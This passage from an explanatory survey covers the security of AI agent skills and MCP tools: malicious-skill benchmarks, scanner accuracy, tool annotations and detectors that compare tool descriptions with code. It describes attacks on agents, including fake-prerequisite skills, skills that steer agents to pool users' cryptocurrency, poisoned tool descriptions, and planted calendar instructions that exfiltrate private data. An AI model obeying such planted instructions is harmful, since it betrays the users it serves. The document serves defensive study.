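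The researchers defined 108 kinds of attack by where the harmful content was (code, instructions or both), what it did, and how the attacker inserted it. A language model with its safety refusals removed wrote example skills for each kind. A coding agent then loaded each skill in a container and received a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Software searched the system records for expected signs of the attack, such as a connection to a named domain, and a different language model judged whether the harmful behaviour had occurred. A sample passed if either check confirmed the attack. Rejected samples went back for revision, and 3,214 of 3,757 eventually passed.

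The verification was stronger for attacks in code, which typically left several matching traces in the records. Attacks through instructions left none, so verifying them depended on the agent's replies and the judging model. The judge also accepted cases in which the agent noticed the malicious instruction and refused it, so passing verification did not always mean that the attack worked. Two researchers also examined 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label.

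The scanners' results varied widely.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
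| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Most scanners did worse when the harm was in a skill's text than when it was in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of attacks through instructions, and only 35.8% of skills that planted false or biased content in the agent's answers. VirusTotal's very low false-alarm rate is probably an underestimate, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

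Guo and colleagues also tested tools built for other purposes. Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector, flagged all 4,000 harmless skills. Pairing prompt-injection detectors with scanners for ordinary software packages did not help. When a flag from either tool was enough, the pairs that caught nearly all the attacks also flagged most harmless skills. When both tools had to flag a skill, the pairs with no false alarms caught at most 5% of the attacks.

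The 703 skills found in the wild would have been a poor test on their own. Of these, 607 relied on a fake prerequisite, as ClawHavoc did, and two accounts had published 569 of the 703. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the wild skills, four times its rate on the full collection. It recognised 99.3% of those that delivered malware, but only three of the 33 that stole credentials directly. AI-Infra-Guard, one of the best scanners overall, fell to 74.0% on the wild skills. A registry that tested scanners only on these skills would mostly be selecting for the ability to recognise a few campaigns.

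Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703, which left 193, and judged 148 of those malicious. They also reviewed the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious and agreed that 95 of them were. They considered 34 of the others harmless and the rest either risky without bad intent or impossible to classify. Some of a scanner's apparent errors may therefore be disagreements among experts about what counts as malicious.

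### How far scanners agree

Most registries can't check a scanner's verdicts against verified answers, but they can compare scanners with one another. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares three scanners on the latest public version of each of the 67,453 skills on ClawHub at the end of May. The researchers work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, which supplied two of the three scanners.

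At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 of the skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three. For any pair of scanners, the skills both flagged were at most 10.4% of those either flagged.

This last figure overstates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, nearly half the catalogue, while static analysis flagged 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged all 4,434 of those, the overlap would have been only 13.5%. It flagged 79% of them. VirusTotal and static analysis are a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills, and their overlap was only 6.5%.

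Koc and colleagues attribute the differences to what each scanner examines. VirusTotal looks for known malware in files, static analysis for risky code and text, and SkillSpector for instructions and permissions that give an agent too much power. For instance, a skill called `granola` copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the login from their desktop app. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub's final review classed it as clean. Both assessments are reasonable, because the skill handles sensitive material but discloses this.

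ClawHub's final verdict was "malicious" for 206 skills. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of these and SkillSpector 6.8%, while no scanner had flagged 24.3%. These numbers don't show which scanner is more accurate, because a language model produced nearly all the verdicts after receiving the scanners' results. VirusTotal may agree with the verdicts partly because the model relied on it. "Malicious" also covered more than attacks on the user. One skill with that verdict openly helped agents get around websites' bot detection.

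### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, close to the rate Liu and colleagues reported. Suppose also that its scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which would put it among the best that Yang and colleagues tested. The scanner would flag 144 malicious skills and 4,992 harmless ones.

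The scanner catches 144 malicious skills and misses 16. It also flags 4,992 of the 99,840 harmless skills, or 5%. Only 2.8% of the 5,136 flagged skills are malicious, and a person reviewing them all at ten minutes each would need 856 hours.

In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless skills it wrongly flags, then:

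share of alarms that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When very few skills are malicious, a scanner's false-positive rate affects the accuracy of its flags far more than its catch rate does. Even if the scanner caught all 160 malicious skills, only 3.1% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the share of harmless skills it wrongly flags from 5% to 0.5% would instead raise that figure to 22%.

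The 2.8% is an illustration, but Liu and colleagues found a similar rate in practice, confirming 3.7% of the skills their first pass had flagged. The rate also depends on how common malicious skills are when the registry scans. If 11.9% of the skills were malicious, as Koi reported for ClawHub in its first weeks, 71% of the skills the same scanner flagged would be malicious.

The scan is still useful even though only a small share of its alarms are correct. In the example, a skill picked at random has a 1 in 625 chance of being malicious. If the scanner did not flag the skill, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,900.

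*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small test in which SkillSpector, run without its language model, scanned 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. These included 30 of the skills that Alfred and Bob's company, Workloft, had written for itself, and 61 skills and commands from a plugin catalogue that it had not installed. The scanner produced 276 findings rated high or critical, not counting thousands from one rule about bundled software libraries. Alfred and Bob read all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven pointed to real weaknesses, and the other 269 were false alarms, including some about security scripts that contained the credential patterns they were meant to block.

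Alfred and Bob then planted ten malicious skills and blocked anything with a high or critical finding. This rule stopped nine of the ten, but it would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. SkillSpector's default threshold would have let four of the ten through. The planted skills used familiar attacks, so the test shows little about how well scanning catches attacks that are carefully concealed. Alfred and Bob treat a block as a signal for a person to review the item, which is practical for 107 items but much harder for 100,000.

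Better instructions can reduce false alarms. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompts to address the errors they had found, then tested it on 300 new skills from MalSkillBench. With GPT-5.4, the average number of false alarms on the 150 harmless skills fell from 66 to 9, and skill-vetter also missed fewer attacks. The new false-alarm rate is about 6%, still slightly worse than the 5% in the example.

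### Bulk campaigns

Scanning still doesn't have to catch everything to be worthwhile. Bulk campaigns account for most of the known malicious skills, and a registry can remove copies of those skills with little effort. If VirusTotal performed as well on the imaginary registry as it did on MalSkillBench's wild skills, it would catch 141 of the 160 malicious skills and raise about 100 false alarms. A small team could review that many in a few days. Unit 42, whose parent company sells security products, reports that ClawHub has removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them malicious.

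However, the calculation probably overstates VirusTotal's performance, because Guo and colleagues found many of the wild skills through public reports of attacks, and antivirus companies had time to add those skills to their records. VirusTotal might do much worse on the day a campaign begins.

The five unblocked skills that Unit 42 reported are a harder test, because ClawHub had already added VirusTotal and its own automated review, ClawScan. Two of them reused ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite, with a new server and different malware. They appeared on 17 May, more than three months after Koi's report, and posed as assistants for TradingView, a website for financial charts. ClawHub's audit gave one a Pass and the other no verdict. A third skill used a server from the earlier attacks. The security company JFrog had publicly reported that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.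 Attackers can often get past a scanner by putting the harmful part somewhere it doesn't scan.

The other two unblocked skills made money from what the agent did for its user. One gave financial advice with product links that earned its publisher a commission, and the publisher could change those links at any time after installation. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to launch a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. An antivirus engine would find little to flag in either skill.

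Five cases can't establish how often ClawHub's scanning failed, since that would require knowing how many malicious skills it blocked in the same months. They do show that the case for simple scanning is strongest when an attacker reuses files or addresses already on record, though a registry can miss even those. A registry can reasonably block a skill automatically when it matches known malware, but stopping the TradingView pair required someone to ask why a chart assistant needed its user to paste a command from another website.

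## What tools declare about their own capabilities

MCP and the Agent Skills format both have fields where authors can state what a tool needs. Someone wondering why a chart assistant needs to run commands could start there. Authors can leave the fields empty, and filling them in doesn't restrict the tool.

### The four MCP annotations

Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had four annotations, which are true-or-false labels that a server's author can attach to a tool. *ToolAnnotations*, a page of MCP's developer documentation, defines each label and gives the default value a host should assume if the author omits it.

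| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, such as deleting a file, and not only additions | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does, and not only with a closed set of data, as a memory tool does | true |

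`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only if the tool is not read-only. A tool that deletes a named file is destructive but idempotent, because deleting the file again changes nothing. A tool that sends email is not idempotent, because each call sends another message. The tool's author could fairly call it non-destructive because it only adds messages, even though the sender can't take an email back.

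The labels also don't describe what a tool reads. A tool that returns the contents of a file of saved passwords modifies nothing, so its developer can accurately mark it read-only. The meaning of `openWorldHint` depends on where the server runs. In a post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) notes that "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the user's own machine.

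By default, a host should treat an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data and contact the outside world. The protocol's designers made the labels optional to keep servers easy to write, and many server authors have left them out.

### Whether a host can believe them

The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but leaves each host to decide which servers it trusts. According to the protocol's post, most hosts trust any server the user has installed. This weakens the rule considerably, because if a user is tricked into installing a malicious server, the host will trust its annotations too.

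Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a host could use a label it can't trust. Each label defaults to the cautious value, so for a host that follows the defaults, a label adds information only when it makes the tool look safer, and a malicious author has every reason to make a tool look safer.

In practice, few hosts use the labels to decide when to ask the user. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to trace what happens to a tool call in the source code of 41 open-source hosts and toolkits for building agents. In 39 of them, marking a tool destructive changed nothing, because the software either asked the user regardless or didn't ask at all. The exceptions were Codex CLI and Qwen Code. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, asks the user unless the labels describe the tool as non-destructive and either read-only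 or closed-world. In Qwen Code, a language model decides whether to ask. The code editor VS Code ignores the destructive label but skips its usual prompt for tools marked read-only.

### Pre-approval in skills

The header of a skill's instruction file can include an `allowed-tools` field, which lists tools that the agent may run without asking. Agent Skills marks the field as experimental and warns that support varies between agents. In a blog post, software developer Willison (2025) cites the field as one example of why the whole format is "quite heavily under-specified".

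Anthropic explains what the field does in Claude Code with an example skill named `commit`. The skill lists `git add`, `git commit` and `git status`, commands used to record changes to a project's files. While the skill is active, Claude can run those commands without asking the user. It can still call every other tool, subject to the user's normal permission settings. To stop a skill from using a tool, the user has to add a separate rule to those settings.

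A reviewer could easily misread the field as a restriction because of its name. If `commit` listed nothing, Claude could run the same commands but might have to ask first. Listing more tools only removes more permission prompts. Anthropic advises users to review the skills in a project before trusting its folder, since "a skill can grant itself broad tool access".

The skill format has no standard field for disclosing that a skill needs a password. The `compatibility` field holds up to 500 characters of ordinary text, such as "Requires Python 3.14+ and uv", and the `metadata` field accepts any labels the author invents. When Pandey and colleagues compared skills' declarations with their contents, they had to leave out access to credentials and to environment variables (settings in which programs often keep secret keys), because the format provided no declarations of such access to check.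 A language model could read a `compatibility` note and look for a mismatch with the skill's contents, but the format doesn't require authors to mention a password.

### Descriptions, grants and limits

A declaration can describe a tool, grant it permissions or limit it. These have very different effects, even when their wording is similar. Suppose a small weather lookup tool needs to contact only one forecasting service.

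A developer might publish an MCP tool with the description "Get current weather for a location" and `readOnlyHint` set to true. These declarations only describe the tool, so they wouldn't prevent its code from also copying the user's contacts file to a stranger's server.

The developer then packages the lookup as a skill with the line `allowed-tools: Bash(curl *)`. This line grants the agent permission to fetch forecasts with `curl`, a common program for transferring data, without asking the user each time. But `curl` can also upload files. If the agent later reads a web page containing a planted instruction to upload the contacts file, it could do so without the user's approval while the skill is active.

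Finally, a cautious user runs the lookup in a sandbox that can connect only to the forecasting service and can't open the user's files. These limits are enforced, so an attempt to read the contacts file fails whatever the developer wrote in the description. The sandbox doesn't limit what the lookup sends to the forecasting service, which still receives every city the user asks about.

Android developers declare the permissions an app needs in a file called a manifest, and the operating system blocks any access that isn't listed there. Browsers do much the same with extensions. A developer who forgets to list the contacts permission soon finds out, because the feature doesn't work. Leaving a tool off a skill's `allowed-tools` list causes an extra prompt at worst, so the skill's author may never notice the omission.

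Pandey and colleagues use this difference to explain why earlier studies found that developers of phone apps and browser extensions mostly requested more permissions than they needed, while skill declarations more often leave capabilities out. An Android manifest may therefore request too much, but a reviewer can still use it to see the most that the app can reach through those permissions. Reviewers cannot establish that limit from MCP annotations or `allowed-tools`.

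### How many tools carry declarations

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted the annotations on remote servers in the official MCP Registry. They took a copy of the registry on 27 July 2026 and requested a tool list from all 9,234 remote servers, without calling any tool. The 4,838 servers that returned lists had 98,291 tools, 74.0% of which had at least one of the four labels.

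`destructiveHint` appeared on 65.8% of the tools, but most of those were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. The hint applied to only 12.9% of all tools, and only 3.1% were marked as destructive.

The share of tools that can do damage is probably much higher than 3.1%. Yao and colleagues examined all the tools in 40 source-code repositories from the registry and classed 319 of 1,519, or 21%, as destructive. Their definition was broader than MCP's and included sending messages and moving money, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They estimated that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor any confirmation step in the server, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 88%.

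One publisher, `pipeworx-io`, accounted for 45.0% of the tools in the census. It ran 1,274 of the servers and set all four labels on each of its 44,227 tools. Without it, the share of tools with at least one label falls from 74.0% to 52.8%, and the share with all four falls from 61.7% to 30.3%. Of the remaining tools, 11.7% have a `destructiveHint` that applies and 3.2% are marked destructive, nearly the same as in the full census.

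The most common combination of labels in the census was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, which appeared on 39.9% of tools. Excluding tools from one publisher, `pipeworx-io`, reduces that to 7.3%. The publisher seems to have used a template, so a label is weak evidence that an author considered the particular tool.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied local servers instead. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 npm packages in the registry and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying any credentials. Only 195 started properly. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Authors had labelled either every tool on a server or none: 72 servers had labels throughout and 122 had no labels at all. (One server offered no tools.)

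Afsar had previously run the same test on 24 hand-picked servers, a mix of official examples and popular projects, and found that 41.5% of their tools had no annotations.

| Sample | Tools | Tools with no annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers that responded (Trofimov and Novikov) | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random draw of local npm servers (Afsar) | 2,766 | 58.8% |
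| Hand-picked servers (Afsar) | about 200 | 41.5% |

All four figures can be right, because they describe different groups. Someone who connected to every remote server that responds would find the 26.0% figure. The 47.2% figure excludes one company's template, so it better reflects what most remote server developers do. Hand-picked sets favour well-maintained projects, and official example servers tend to have annotations. Afsar's random sample avoids that bias, but it covers only local servers published on npm, which made up 30.7% of the registry in August 2026.

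The results also depend on whether a study counts tools or servers. Afsar gave every server an equal chance of selection, but in a count of tools, a server with 300 tools has 300 times the weight of a server with one. Among servers with tools, 63% had no annotations. Both studies also exclude servers that didn't work, which were about half of each sample. Like the malware audits, neither accounts for how often people use a tool.

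Declarations are rarer among skills. Pandey and colleagues could read the headers of 6,061 skills on ClawHub and skillsmp, and found `allowed-tools` in 770 of them (12.7%). The rate was 17.7% on ClawHub and 9.9% on skillsmp. Most of these `allowed-tools` lists didn't match what their skills could do.

### Proposals for richer fields

In March 2026, five proposals for new MCP annotations or closely related features were open. Contributors from GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of them, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps while running MCP in production. Another would add a broad set of labels for company policies and user interfaces. The other three would each add one hint (`secretHint`, `trustedHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`).

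Several of these proposals respond to a problem the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is easy to exploit for data theft if it can read private data, receive content from strangers and send messages out. A stranger can then, for example, plant an instruction in a calendar invitation that tells the agent to look up something private and send it to them. The three abilities may come from three separate servers, each harmless alone. If each tool had a label for the abilities it adds, a host could detect when a session had all three and block the last step or ask the user. The four existing hints aren't specific enough for this, though `openWorldHint` covers part of it.

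Progress on new tool annotations has been slow. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, set up a group to study the proposals together. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification. One open question is whether labels should be able to change between calls. This would help with a tool that can both list and delete files, because any fixed label would sometimes be wrong. The charter listed the proposals on trust and sensitivity and on broader labels as drafts. The protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, with entries as late as October 2026, contains no new tool annotation.

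The Agent Skills format is at a similar stage. Pandey and colleagues found four proposals in the format's public repository for fields that would declare credentials, capabilities, environment access or required permissions. All four were still open in late August 2026. Researchers have also designed SkillGuard, a full permission manifest for skills.

New fields in a tool's declaration would give reviewers more to check, but developers could still leave them blank or fill them in falsely. The MCP maintainers suggest asking whether each proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. They argue that if an annotation is useful only when it is true, the software that controls access should provide the guarantee.

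### When to rely on self-declaration

Self-declared labels are most useful when the tool's author is honest and the host knows who the author is. A company that runs its own MCP servers can require accurate labels and set rules based on them, such as asking for approval before any destructive call. The author usually knows better than a scanner whether a call can be undone. Accurate labels also help when the model makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction, because they can trigger an approval request before `delete_file` runs, which gives the user a chance to stop it.

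A malicious tool can be labeled `readOnlyHint: true` as easily as a safe one, so the label offers no protection against an attacker. Even an accurate label describes only one tool, and the danger may come from the other tools in the session. The maintainers advise hosts to use labels from untrusted servers only as information for the user, and to rely on network controls or sandboxes for guarantees.

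A host can still use labels cautiously by asking the user about every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. Yao and colleagues estimated the effect by pairing 269 destructive tools with 25 applications. After weighting the tools to represent the wider registry, they estimated that applications on default settings would run the tool without enforced human approval in 60.7% of pairs. If every application followed this rule, the figure would fall to 5.4%. However, for tools that had looked destructive but turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and people who see that many prompts may stop reading them.

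The remaining 5.4% involve destructive tools that their authors labelled safe. Across all 41 hosts and toolkits, the figure is at least 10.6% when it includes destructive tools that the researchers' automated search missed. Some of these labels may reflect honest disagreement about what counts as destructive. A host that relies on the labels can't tell those cases from lies or mistakes without looking at the code.

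## Comparing a tool's description with its code

An auditor who has the source code can check whether a tool does what its author claims. The weather tool that quietly keeps a history of the user's cities would fail this check. Shi and colleagues call this fault description-code inconsistency (DCI). They wrote a program to detect it and ran the program on 2,214 MCP servers.

### Seven kinds of mismatch

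Shi and colleagues treat a tool *T* as a pair, (*D*, *C*). *D* is everything the model can see: the tool's name, input schema and description. *C* is the code. The tool is inconsistent if:

DCI(*T*) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ (phi) stands for functionality, the job the tool does. Φ_claim is the functionality that *D* states or implies, and Φ_act is what *C* provides. Ψ (psi) stands for side effects, such as changed files or data sent over the network. Ψ_claim is the set of side effects that *D* discloses, and Ψ_act is the set that *C* produces. The symbol ∨ means "or", and ⊈ means "is not contained in".

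The formula requires a tool's claimed functionality to match its actual functionality, without claiming too much or too little. It is less strict about side effects, where only omissions count as inconsistencies. If a developer warns that a tool may write to the disk, the tool is still consistent if it never does.

The definition yields seven subtypes, which a simple file-search tool can illustrate.

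| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Searches local files and cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
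| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the entire disk, then searches |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Lets every account on the machine read and change the folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

These subtypes can overlap. Searching cloud storage also sends the file name over the network, so one reviewer might call the search undeclared functionality and another might call it data leakage. A tool can also have both faults, but the researchers count each tool only once, under its main subtype.

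### How DCIChecker works

The program, DCIChecker, analyses servers written in Python without running them. It first finds each tool's registration, the line of code that makes a function available to the model. Developers can register a tool by placing a marker above a function, creating a tool object or calling a command such as `add_tool`. DCIChecker then extracts the tool's name, schema and description from the registration, along with the function that runs when the model calls the tool. If a developer uses the marker without writing a description, the MCP toolkit uses the function's docstring instead, a comment normally written for other programmers. If there is no docstring either, the model gets no description.

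The registered function often does little by itself. A weather function might call a helper that fetches the forecast, and that helper might call another that writes the history file. DCIChecker follows these calls through the project's own files to a depth of three, skipping routine libraries such as those for arithmetic and dates. About 85% of the tools that Shi and colleagues measured went no deeper than two layers. At the third layer, only 4.7% of the remaining calls led to more of the project's own code.

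DCIChecker also lists sensitive calls, such as those that contact the network, run commands or read environment variables. It records their details where it can, including any web address written into the code. If the code computes the address at runtime, the list contains only a placeholder.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the description with the collected code twice, once to judge whether they are consistent (the direct prompt) and once to judge whether they are inconsistent (the reverse prompt). Both prompts define the seven subtypes, and the model answers each with an explanation, a score and a label. DCIChecker accepts the result if the two labels agree. If they differ, even if only in the subtype, the model is given both explanations in a third prompt and decides whether the alleged fault is real and significant or "a trivial nitpick".

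### Why it asks twice

Shi and colleagues tested each prompt alone on 400 real tools. Two of the researchers had independently checked every tool, and a third had settled their disagreements. Together, the three judged 197 tools inconsistent and 203 consistent.

| Method | Inconsistent tools found | Consistent tools wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt only | 93 (47.2%) | 4 |
| Reverse prompt only | 197 (100%) | 53 |
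| Both prompts, with arbitration | 192 (97.5%) | 8 |

When asked about consistency, the model approved more than half of the faulty tools. When asked about inconsistency, it caught them all but also objected to a quarter of the sound ones, so a test on faulty tools alone would have made the second prompt look perfect. The wording seems to have changed how readily the model objected more than how well it understood the code. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how models review code for vulnerabilities, cites an experiment with a similar result, in which notes about a function's author, or about an earlier verdict of "safe", mainly affected how readily eight models flagged the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) adds that the effect of such a bias depends on both the vulnerable and the harmless samples.

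The two prompts disagreed on 153 of the 400 real tools (38%), but on only 13% of 560 test pairs. The researchers had used a model to help plant a fault in half of those pairs. The direct prompt alone caught 91.8% of the planted faults, so they were probably more obvious than the ones developers leave in real software.

Neither prompt is good enough alone, but the direct prompt may not be necessary. The reverse prompt found every fault in the real sample, so rechecking what it flagged might have worked just as well. The researchers did not test that approach or a single neutral question.

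### How common inconsistency is

DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from the 2,214 servers, which came from public marketplaces. It could check only the 17,030 tools that had descriptions. It flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.20% of those it could check. These inconsistent tools were on 775 servers, or 35% of the total.

Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that many descriptions advertise features their developers intended to build. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of cases, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8% of those checked. The headline rate of one tool in ten is therefore a poor measure of how many tools secretly do something harmful.

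Just 183 servers, each with three or more inconsistent tools, accounted for 60.3% of all cases. On servers with several faulty tools, about two thirds of the faults were of that server's most common subtype, perhaps because developers reuse templates and habits. An auditor who finds one fault on a server therefore has good reason to check its other tools.

The true rate of inconsistent tools is probably higher than 11.20%. The researchers drew their 400 test tools from DCIChecker's own results, 200 that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed. In the full survey, passed tools outnumbered flagged ones by eight to one, so the test sample gives too little weight to the inconsistent tools that DCIChecker missed. Five of the 200 passed tools were inconsistent. At that rate, DCIChecker would have missed about 380 inconsistent tools in the full survey, while correctly flagging about 1,830. Its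 recall, the share of inconsistent tools it catches, would be about 83% instead of 97.5%, and about 13% of the checked tools would be inconsistent. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 120 to 870.

### How other detectors compare

An earlier program, MCPDiff, looks for functions that a server's documentation leaves out (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Don’t believe everything you read*). It traces chains of function calls and has a language model summarise what each chain does. The model also summarises the project's README and similar files. MCPDiff then calculates how much of the code's behaviour the documentation describes.

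Among 10,240 servers, 1,393 (13.6%) had a match below 80%, including 314 below 40%. One server examined, `longport-mcp`, connects agents to a financial service, but its documentation omitted the functions that place and cancel trades. The documentation for another, `zerops-mcp`, described read-only GitHub access, but the server had a function that could change user information.

These gaps are in documentation written for people. The model reads the tool descriptions, which could still accurately describe a function missing from the README. MCPDiff also starts from every function that nothing else in the project calls, and the server may never offer some of these as tools.

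Shi and colleagues compared DCIChecker with MCPDiff, two scanners for MCP servers (Snyk's Agent Scan and MCP-Shield), and two general code scanners (Semgrep and Bandit).

| Detector | Planted faults found (of 280) | Real faults found (of 197) |
|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | 263 | 192 |
| MCPDiff | 112 | 90 |
| Agent Scan | 69 | 50 |
| Bandit | 58 | 34 |
| MCP-Shield | 8 | 21 |
| Semgrep | 12 | 5 |

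DCIChecker was almost guaranteed to score well on the real faults, because 192 of the 197 came from tools it had already flagged. The planted faults are a fairer test, though they follow the researchers' own taxonomy. DCIChecker did worst on ambiguous descriptions, finding 26 of 40.

MCPDiff found 38 of the 40 planted data leaks but only 11 of the 40 overclaims, which it ignores by design. It may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had to rebuild it from its published description. Semgrep and Bandit were built to find insecure code regardless of the tool's description, but Bandit still caught 31 of the data leaks.

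The comparison also leaves out the other detectors' false alarms, so a scanner that flagged every tool would have ranked first. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, and that fewer than half of the alerts checked by hand were correct.

Two other programs apply the same idea to skills. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called SkillScope on 4,556 skills that contain code. Human reviewers examined every skill, not just a sample of the program's verdicts. SkillScope found 96.5% of the inconsistent skills, and 84.8% of its flags were correct.

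The reviewers found that 9.4% of the skills had security-relevant behaviour outside the scope of their descriptions, such as reading an access key and sending it to an outside address. In another 24.3%, the description was only less detailed than the code. For example, an author might write that a skill produces a report without naming the file it creates. An auditor who counted every missing detail as a fault would reject a third of the skills. The similarity between the 9.4% and the 9.93% for MCP tools is largely a coincidence, since SkillScope ignores overclaiming and counts whole skills.

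Skills are harder to check than MCP tools because their prose can both describe behaviour and cause it. An agent will carry out the instruction "Run the synchronisation script and upload its result", so it counts as code in the comparison. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort each passage into claims and actions. A program then checks that every claim has a matching action and every action has a matching claim. On 633 skills, the method caught 89.0% of the inconsistent ones, and 86.9% of its flags were correct. It was much worse at locating the fault, finding 58.1% of the 442 that reviewers had marked. About a third of the locations it reported were wrong, so a person would still have to read the skill.

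### Consequences and remedies

Shi and colleagues use eight tools from their survey to explain how a mismatch could cause problems. One is described as providing local weather forecasts but looks up exchange rates, so an agent that chose it would fail at its task. Another places orders on the MAX exchange and, according to its description, requires the user to approve each order first, but the code submits the order immediately. A third is described as converting PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside service. A document tool that should only return text also leaves a file on the disk, and these files could pile up. Another tool repeats a message back to the agent and adds the server's secret key.

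The researchers found these problems by reading code and did not run the tools against live services, so the examples show possible harm, with no known victims. Some may have innocent explanations, though a malicious developer could write the same code and offer the same explanations. The secret key goes to the agent and not to a stranger, which suggests test code that someone forgot to remove. The developer of the trading tool may have expected the host to ask for approval, but many hosts don't by default.

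Under the proposed remedies, developers should update the description whenever the code changes, claim only features that exist, and disclose side effects and unusually high costs. Hosts should check tools before showing them to the model, isolate doubtful ones, and ask the user before any action that changes something. Registries should require evidence of consistency before publication, display the results to users, and reject clear mismatches.

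The study did not test any of these remedies. A registry that refused every server with a flagged tool would have rejected a third of the servers surveyed, often because the developer had overstated a feature. About 4% of the flags, covering roughly 76 tools, would also have been wrong. It would be more practical to send the findings to the developer and reject only servers with undisclosed data transfers or similar behaviour. The official MCP Registry would first have to collect the code and the tool descriptions.

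### Drift, deceit and hidden code

A reviewer cannot tell from a mismatch alone why it exists. The developer may have added a feature and forgotten to update the description, or may have left the feature out of the description so that nobody would notice it. The text and code can be identical in both cases. For this reason, He and colleagues do not judge intent. A reviewer who needs to do so has to look at other evidence, such as where the data goes and how the developer responds to a report.

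Comparing a tool's description with its code can also help detect tool poisoning, because hidden instructions in a description usually have no counterpart in the code. In *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, Song, Dai and Tao (2026) had a model summarise a tool's code and then look for anything in the description that the summary didn't support. They tested the method on 377 poisoned tools and 126 harmless ones. The best model judged 93.8% of the tools correctly, but wrongly flagged about one in eight of the harmless ones.

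A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, flagged every poisoned tool when it read only the descriptions, but it also flagged 91.3% of the harmless ones. With the code summaries, it wrongly flagged only 9.5% of the harmless tools but missed 7.4% of the poisoned ones.

Nearly all of the best model's false alarms involved test tools whose code only simulated the features in their descriptions. Those tools were inconsistent by Shi and colleagues' definition, and flagging them counted as an error only because the experiment tested for attacks.

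An attacker can avoid a mismatch by being open about what a tool does. Suppose an email tool has the description "keeps a copy of each message on our server for backup". The code does that, so the tool passes the comparison, and the user may never read the description. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method would approve a harmful tool if its author described it accurately.

An attacker could also write comments in the code to mislead the model reviewing it. *Trusting the Tool* cites conflicting evidence on whether this works. One study found that invented safety claims in comments got vulnerable code past model-based detectors, while another found no significant effect on leading models in 100 samples.

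All of these methods need the code, so they can't check a remote server unless its operator publishes the source. Even then, an outsider can't easily confirm that the server is running the published version. DCIChecker is more limited still because it analyzes only Python, the language of nearly 40% of working MCP servers. It would have missed the line that copied users' emails in `postmark-mcp`, a JavaScript package, even though it is designed to detect that kind of mismatch.

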